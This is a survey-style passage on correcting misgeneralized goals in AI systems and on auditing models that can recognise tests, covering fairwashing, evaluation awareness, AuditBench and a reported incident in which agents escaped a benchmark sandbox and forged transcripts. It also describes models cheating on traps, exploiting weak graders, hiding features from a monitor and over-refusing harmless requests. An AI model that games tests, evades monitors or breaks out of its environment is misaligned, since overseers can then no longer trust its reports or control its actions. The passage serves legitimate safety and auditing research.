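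A simpler method, from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), is to train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model with more weight on those examples. In the invented version of CoinRun, 1,000 levels would include 20 with the coin moved, and the running agent would fail in 18 of them. If each failure counts 50 times, those 18 levels have a total weight of 900 and the other 982 levels a total weight of 982. The running agent's score then drops from 98.2 to 52 per cent, while a coin-seeking agent that succeeds in 97 per cent of each of these two groups stays at 97 per cent.

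Training a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points across four image and text tasks, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The worst-group gain was three quarters of that from group DRO, which had group labels for all the training data. The method still requires a small set of examples with group labels, which Liu and colleagues used to decide how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its errors. It also depends on the first model making informative errors, and an agent trained to reach a coin that never moves makes none that show whether it learned to pursue the coin or the location.

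*Discover and Cure* (2023) tries to name the unwanted feature before correcting for it. It searches a bank of concepts for ones that vary between subsets of the data, as spurious features often do. The paper acknowledges that the bank itself may be biased.

### Searching for levels with high regret

In a game or simulator, developers can generate new situations as well as reweight old ones. They could train the agent on whichever levels it scores worst in, but some levels are impossible, and training on them teaches nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore uses regret:

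regret of policy π in level θ = best achievable score in θ − score of π in θ

In minimax-regret training, one program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels. Regret is high when the agent runs past a coin it could easily have reached, and zero when the level is impossible. The developers do not have to say which wrong goal they suspect.

The paper proves that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the space searched. This version of the theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. If scores range from 0 to 1, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still come within ε of the best average, as long as the share of levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one is no more than ε.

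The researchers tested this in three small maze games. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 per cent in two of the games and 1 per cent in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest method, which made edited copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best achievable score exactly, was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

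Such exact calculations are possible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. A more realistic version used the agent's best score so far in a level to estimate the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The separating levels had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score in them by luck, and the method therefore underestimated the agent's regret.

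When no levels separated the intended goal from the proxy, the search succeeded only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into one that did. This improves on reweighting, which can never create a missing example. But someone must still build a space of situations that includes the revealing ones, and the reward must be correct in all of them. Rewarding an agent for reaching a coin is correct wherever the coin is, but for an assistant, the rare situations are often the ones in which people are least sure what to reward.

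### Learning several rules and choosing one

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a developer can also train a model to learn more than one. Lee and colleagues propose a network with two or more "heads" that make separate predictions. All the heads must classify the labelled examples correctly. On unlabelled examples from a new setting, a penalty pushes their predictions towards statistical independence, so the heads tend to rely on different features. If the training data show only cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single picture of a cow on sand.

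This worked on a version of the bird images with no exceptions in training. The better of two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary pair of networks. On the digits and vehicles, where group DRO did no better than chance, accuracy exceeded 75 per cent, and one well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head. A person could also choose without a label by looking at which part of the image each head relied on.

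The company Aligned AI applied this idea to CoinRun in 2023. According to *CoinRun*, its system explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, received no reward there, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the one for the coin. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59 per cent for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.4 per cent. The company called this a solution to the problem, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the company did not publish the algorithm.

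Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) eventually published the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the examples where they already disagree most, instead of making them independent. The user sets a minimum for how often the rules should differ in the new data. With the minimum at 10 per cent, the method beat the other methods when the rules differed on 10 per cent of examples. With the minimum at 50 per cent, it was best when they differed on half or more, but did poorly when they differed on fewer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found that earlier methods of this kind were highly sensitive to the new data. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the right minimum, but they chose its threshold knowing the correct answers.

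Their experiments used image and text classifiers, so they do not show whether the CoinRun result extends to other agents. The experiment closest to alignment tested the detection of measurement tampering, in which an AI system may fake the measurements that people use to check its work. For example, sensors may report that a diamond is still in its vault when it is gone. The method was trained on labelled cases where the measurements were accurate and unlabelled cases where some might be faked, then tested on distinguishing real successes from faked ones. On the diamond task, it came within about 1 percentage point of the best existing detector, as measured by how often each ranked a real success above a fake. On a second task, about generated stories, it beat the simpler baselines but not the best detector. The language models in these tests had at most about a billion parameters.

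For unknown goals, this approach requires less of a developer than most fairness tools do, because nobody has to name the wrong goal in advance and the new situations need no labels until the end. But the goals must diverge in some of those situations, and a person must be able to recognise the right candidate. This is easy when the choice is between pictures of a coin and a wall, but it would be much harder with two reward functions for an assistant that manages a company's accounts, particularly if they differed only in transactions that the person did not understand. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the heads may disagree about some irrelevant feature, in which case none of the candidates may be right.

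### Paired examples and penalties

A developer who knows which feature the model shouldn't rely on has more direct options. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) considers a model that diagnoses patients from medical notes. If one doctor sees most of the heart patients, the model may learn to predict heart disease from that doctor's writing style. Counterfactual data augmentation adds versions of each note as other doctors might have written it, keeping the diagnosis the same, so the writing style no longer predicts the disease.

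Pairs of examples can also teach a model which differences should change its answer. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used pairs of nearly identical examples with different right answers, such as two reviews that differ in one decisive word. They trained the model to be sensitive to the difference within each pair, and its performance improved on data unlike the training set.

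The third family of methods leaves the data alone and minimises

L(θ) + λD(θ)

where L is the ordinary loss, D measures how much the model's output depends on the unwanted feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose D is the square of the gap in approval rates between two groups of loan applicants. One model makes errors in 10 per cent of cases and has a gap of 20 points. Another makes errors in 12 per cent and has a gap of 5 points. With λ = 1, their totals are 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and 0.12 + 0.0025 = 0.1225, so training prefers the fairer model. With λ = 0, it prefers the more accurate one.

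Penalizing the agent for depending on the end of the level fails in CoinRun's original levels. The coin is always at the end, so an agent whose route did not depend on the end could not depend on the coin either. Augmentation would work, because copies of the levels with the coin moved would add cases where the two are apart. But a developer would need to have already found the problem to know to make those copies.

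Both methods suit reward models, since the features that mislead them are often easy to name. People tend to prefer answers that are long or that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length and flattery. A developer can add pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other and teach the reward model to score them equally. The training should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better because it contains something useful, or the reward model may learn to ignore substance as well as length. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty method by Papadatos and Freedman, who trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy inside a reward model and lowered the reward according to the classifier's score. This method requires labelled examples of sycophancy.

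Some errors in a reward model don't correspond to anything an editor could change in an answer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that learns only from her choice cannot tell which is true, and may cook her more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

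Their mathematical example shows that this can lead to the worst possible result. An agent waits in a state with no reward for 100 steps on average, passes through a preparatory state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20, and returns to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the reward model, trained on examples of people choosing the preparatory state on their way to the goal, assigns that state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this model, a full cycle gives about 0.21 per step (21/102), whereas staying in the preparatory state gives 1. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step.

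Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices leads to rewarding means as if they were ends when people choose with the future in mind. To reveal this error, the developer would need choices in which the means no longer leads to the end, such as one where vegetables do nothing for Alice's health. Padded copies of answers would not reveal it.

### Consistency training

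A developer can turn a paired-input test of sycophancy into a training method by training the model to respond in the same way to both prompts. Irpan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each in which the user expressed a preference for a wrong answer. In one of their methods, they recorded the model's answer to the original question and trained the model to give the same answer to the altered version. Because the model supplies the target answers, the developer does not have to write them and they are never out of date.

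The other method trained the model's internal activity by penalising the squared difference between its activations for the two prompts, over the text they share at the end. An earlier experiment had suggested this might work. When the researchers copied the activations for the plain question into a small Gemma model as it processed the altered one, the model resisted the user's suggestion 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent.

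They then tested the trained models on questions from a different exam. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model did not choose the wrong answer that the user had suggested:

| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
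| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

The gains are solid for the Gemma models but small for Gemini, the most capable of the five. Accuracy on the plain questions hardly changed after training on answers, rising slightly for the Gemma models and falling by 1.2 points for Gemini. A standard alternative trained the models to prefer the answer they gave to the plain question over the one they gave to the altered question. This instead lowered Gemini's resistance from 86 to 73 per cent.

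Consistency training makes a model copy its own behaviour, so a model that answers the plain question badly will learn to answer badly every time. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test cannot rule this out, because the user's suggestion was always wrong in both training and testing. A model that disregarded every suggestion would therefore do very well.

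This problem was clearer when the researchers used the same method against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But on a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, the share Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent. The researchers attribute part of this loss to how they chose among training runs, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce it.

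### Removing the symptom or the goal

All these methods train against something a developer can measure, such as a low score in one group or a difference between two answers. The measurement can improve without the model getting closer to the developer's goal. For example, the networks that memorised every blond man in their training data showed no sign of the problem in their training scores, but it reappeared when they saw new faces. A more worrying example is the loan model in *MONA*, which encoded nationality to hide it from its monitor.

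The evidence is ambiguous on whether consistency training removes a model's disposition to please users. As one Gemma model learned to give the same answers to plain and altered questions, its activations for the two grew further apart, so it evidently still represented the user's opinion. This does not show that it was still disposed to please the user, because a model that represents an opinion but rightly doesn't base its answer on it would also have different activations. Training on activations brought them closer together, as intended, but reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. Two models can therefore improve equally on a test for different internal reasons. Editing internal directions after training carries a similar risk, since Nadaf found that a misaligned disposition could survive such edits.

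The maze experiments give better evidence of a changed goal. The researchers tested trained agents with the cheese in 122 positions in the same maze. Agents trained on more separating levels, or with a stronger regret-based method, reached the cheese in more of these positions. That is hard to explain if the agents had only memorised exceptions to the rule of going to the corner. But some agents found the cheese only in certain parts of the maze, so a repair can be partial, and a test with only a few positions could miss this.

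Training in new situations rules out goals that fail there, but not any that still succeed. If developers moved the coin but always kept it on the ground, they would rule out "run to the end" but not "go to the nearest object on the ground". They can learn more by testing with a kind of change they did not use in training. For example, after training a model to resist wrong suggestions in multiple-choice questions, they might check whether it accepts correct ones, or whether it still praises a bad essay when the user wrote it.

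Good results on such tests may have more than one explanation, because a model that had learned to please whoever scores it would also stop flattering users once flattery lowered its score. To detect such a model, a developer would need a test like the one Højmark and colleagues built from synthetic documents.

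## Auditing systems that can recognise a test

An auditor who calculates impact ratios for a hiring tool assumes the tool will score next month's applicants in the same way. The tool cannot detect who is running it, but the company that owns it can, and may want to show auditors a fairer version than the one it uses.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) called this practice fairwashing. They showed how a company could search for a simple set of rules that matches most of its model's decisions but treats groups more equally, then present those rules as an explanation of the model. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A set of rules that rejects ten of those men and approves ten more women would approve 50 of each, yet still match 180 of the lender's 200 decisions. An auditor who accepts explanations that are 90 per cent accurate would conclude that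 the lender treats men and women equally.

A company can also switch between models automatically. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked two popular tools that explain a decision by feeding the model many altered copies of a person's data. The copies often look unlike real people's data, so the researchers trained a detector to spot them. Their system sent real people's data to a model that judged by race and the altered copies to a harmless model. The explanations then mostly pointed to the features the harmless model used.

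An auditor who can read the whole program will find the detector. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that auditors need a model's internals and the developer's code and documents, as well as the model's outputs. An auditor without such access can still pick some past applicants without warning, submit their data again, and compare the results with the decisions they received. If the audited model and the real one give different decisions for 5 per cent of applicants, a random sample of 60 will reveal at least one difference about 95 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) presents a way to choose the questions so that any model giving the same answers must have nearly the same gap between groups. If a company later swaps in a much less fair model, that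 model will have to answer some of the questions differently.

### When the model itself notices

These checks look for a false explanation or a second model. A language model can behave differently under test without either, because the same weights run in the audit and in use, and no line of code switches between the two behaviours. Repeating a test won't reveal the difference, since the test contains the same clues and the answers will match. An unannounced test doesn't help if the wording of the scenario shows that it is a test. The results may mislead the developer as well as the auditor.

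Tests of language models contain many such clues. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model conduct about 4,100 investigations, using some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Anthropic warns that simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, and that flaws in a simulated computer system can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Starting from real sessions makes a test more realistic, but Anthropic does this sparingly, partly because a session recorded with one model looks unnatural to another.

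Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions being tested, but this can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. *Section 4a*, another summary of the same system card, reports that evidence from inside the model suggested it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts.

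One source of such internal evidence is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. The tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without saying so.

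With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used the tool mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the results show what can happen but not how often. In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and recommending a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions of the model's internal activity included "reward-model scoring example".

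Recognising a test did not always improve the model's behaviour. In some transcripts, internal evidence suggested that the model had identified the setting as a fake one built to test whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In others, it took an unauthorised action that it had apparently identified as bait. If a model does harm because it has classified its situation as fake, an audit may overstate how often it would do so in ordinary use. The model may also do real harm when it mistakes ordinary use for a test. Anthropic now scores this risk separately, and found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to take dangerous actions after classifying its situation as fake.

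### How much does it change the results?

When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it had a judge model score the internal evidence in each transcript. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

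The missing estimate matters because an audit can understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43 per cent of an audit's conversations, the audit will measure a rate of 0.57 × 2, or 1.14 per cent. The auditor could recover the true rate by dividing by 0.57, but only if the model is equally likely to recognise every kind of test. If it recognises every scenario in which it would otherwise misbehave, the audit will measure a rate of zero, and dividing by 0.57 will not correct it.

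A paired-input test can measure the effect more directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2, the general-access version of Mythos 5.2, in an environment that offers an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

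The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave, and testing a different reminder could have checked this. But other results suggest the same thing. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across the whole set of traps, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task with exploitable flaws. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, which the benchmark average would not have suggested.

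Auditors could also try to suppress a model's recognition of a test by editing internal directions, as in the work on racial bias. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add harmless notes to its code only when it detected a test. Editing its internal activity made it behave during tests as it did in use. Because the researchers had trained this difference into the model, they knew how it should behave in use. An auditor of a commercial model would not have that knowledge to check the result against.

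### Searching for behaviours nobody has named

Even a perfectly realistic test can reveal only the behaviour it covers. Most of the methods in earlier sections start from a suspected feature or fault, but an auditor looking for a misgeneralized goal may have no particular feature or fault in mind. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of how well such a search works. It uses 56 models, each built to have a hidden behaviour, meaning one that the model shows in some situations but does not admit to when asked.

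There are 14 behaviours, with four models for each. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more peppy, appear in many conversations. Others need a particular setting, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or hard-coding the answers to pass the tests for an impossible programming task. All the models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from invented documents that described it. Within each half, some models resist confessing more strongly than others.

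The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It knew that the model had a planted behaviour but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 times per set. The table gives its success rate with ordinary chat and with some of the added tools:

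| Added tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Continuing an answer already begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
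| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tool has the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format. Among models that had learned from documents, it succeeded on 86.6 per cent of those that resisted confession less and 82.6 per cent of those that resisted more. Its overall success rate was 58.0 per cent and each of the four groups has 14 models, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on models that had learned from conversations. The tool seems to work largely because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will write similar documents when prompted to continue text.

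The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on conversations and resisted confessing more strongly. The investigator succeeded with them 22.2 per cent of the time, averaged over all the tools. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best of the other three beat it by 2.1 percentage points.

Some audits still worked well. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A disparity test could measure this difference if the auditor thought of comparing employers. The investigator rarely found the behaviour through ordinary chat. When a helper model's prompts led the target to write messages as the user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator that employer was the feature to vary. The investigator then asked how the target treated people from different companies,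 and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Before giving tools to the investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues checked many of them separately. In one check, a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. A tool could pass this check and still fail to help an investigator who hadn't been told the behaviour.

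The investigator often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, it never tried it. When it could write the beginning of an answer for the target to continue, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved this by generating 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, which explains most of the difference between the assisted and unassisted versions in the table.

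Other tools distracted the investigators. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer a model opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those using ordinary chat, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped them find the models that defer to mistaken users, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for ordinary chat. But they found the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

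Investigators did not always guess correctly, even with good evidence. For the model that hard-codes answers, a sparse autoencoder found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never gave the model an impossible task. For the increasingly peppy model, the Petri summaries plainly described its rising enthusiasm, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy. A human auditor could make the same mistakes, although a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably make fewer.

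Tools that looked inside the model helped less than the best behavioural tools. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and was less resistant to confessing. They left the rate at about 34 per cent on equally resistant models trained on conversations, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two more resistant groups.

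One exception was a model that opposes the regulation of AI when discussing specific laws. Ordinary chat exposed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and adding activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity, raised it to 14. Two of the assisted behavioural tools reached 15. These figures may overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed them using 12 models that included this one.

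### Implanted behaviours and accidental goals

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each behaviour explicitly and narrowly, and that earlier research found easily readable traces of such training inside models. A goal that arises by accident over months of varied training may be spread more widely through the network. Documents describing the trained behaviours made the best tool so effective, but an accidental goal is unlikely to come with any, just as none described the CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the end of the level.

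The investigator's task also differs from a real audit. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a model that has none. The investigator also gets ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. In a real audit, a list of ten suspicions would contain at least nine false alarms if the model had only one fault, and ten if it had none.

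The benchmark also provides little evidence about models that recognise tests. Its models deny their behaviours when questioned, but they were not trained to behave well whenever they detected an audit. Flattery, for example, still appears in their ordinary answers. Behavioural tools may therefore lose their advantage on a model that hides the behaviour itself. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which auditors who could see only models' outputs failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

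The case for using the benchmark is that researchers can't measure how well a search works without knowing what it should find, and they rarely know this for accidental goals. Several of the planted behaviours, including deference to mistaken users, hard-coded tests and invented citations, resemble faults that ordinary training has produced. Accidental faults may be easier to find in one respect, since a model that has never learned to deny a fault may report it.

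It seems reasonable to give tools' failures on the benchmark more weight than their successes. If a tool cannot find a narrow behaviour that researchers planted in a model, it is unlikely to find a diffuse goal in a model that may not have one. A successful tool may only be exploiting the way researchers planted the behaviour, as raw text completion apparently does. The ranking of tools is also uncertain, because it changed with the training method.

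### Reading internal activity

Auditors have an obvious reason to look inside a model that can recognise tests. A deceptive model can easily say what an auditor wants to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once accepted this argument but later rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks people who make it judge behavioural tests strictly but overlook equally fundamental problems with interpretability tools. The *AuditBench* results partly support him.

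Internal tools have improved since those tests. On a different benchmark built around one deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators with natural language autoencoders did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) adds evidence from faults that nobody planted. It reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to obtain rewards, and describes probes (simple classifiers that read internal activity) that detect it. Each probe targets a fault that researchers have already named, so it helps more with monitoring than with open-ended search.

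In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it had proved difficult to explain completely how models work, and that the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress, and Anthropic bases monitors for models in use on them. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

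Lindsey also explains that the alternative, reading a model's chain of thought, is getting weaker. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its chain of thought may reveal less. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned from full explanations of networks to more practical work.

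### What outside auditors can see

Outside auditors seldom have these internal tools. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

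Those transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete them because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones. Henry argues that the investigators needed to see inside the model. He concedes that this might not have settled the matter, since tools for reading such long and complicated episodes are still immature.

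Even the behavioural tools in *AuditBench* require more access than most customers have. For Opus 4.6 and later Claude models, Anthropic doesn't generally let outside users write the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. An auditor limited to the public product therefore couldn't use one of the three best tools on those models.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would address the risk that a company shows auditors a different model from the one it uses. It would help less with a model that recognises tests, because the internal teams have that problem too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing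 as if the science were further along than it is. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report.
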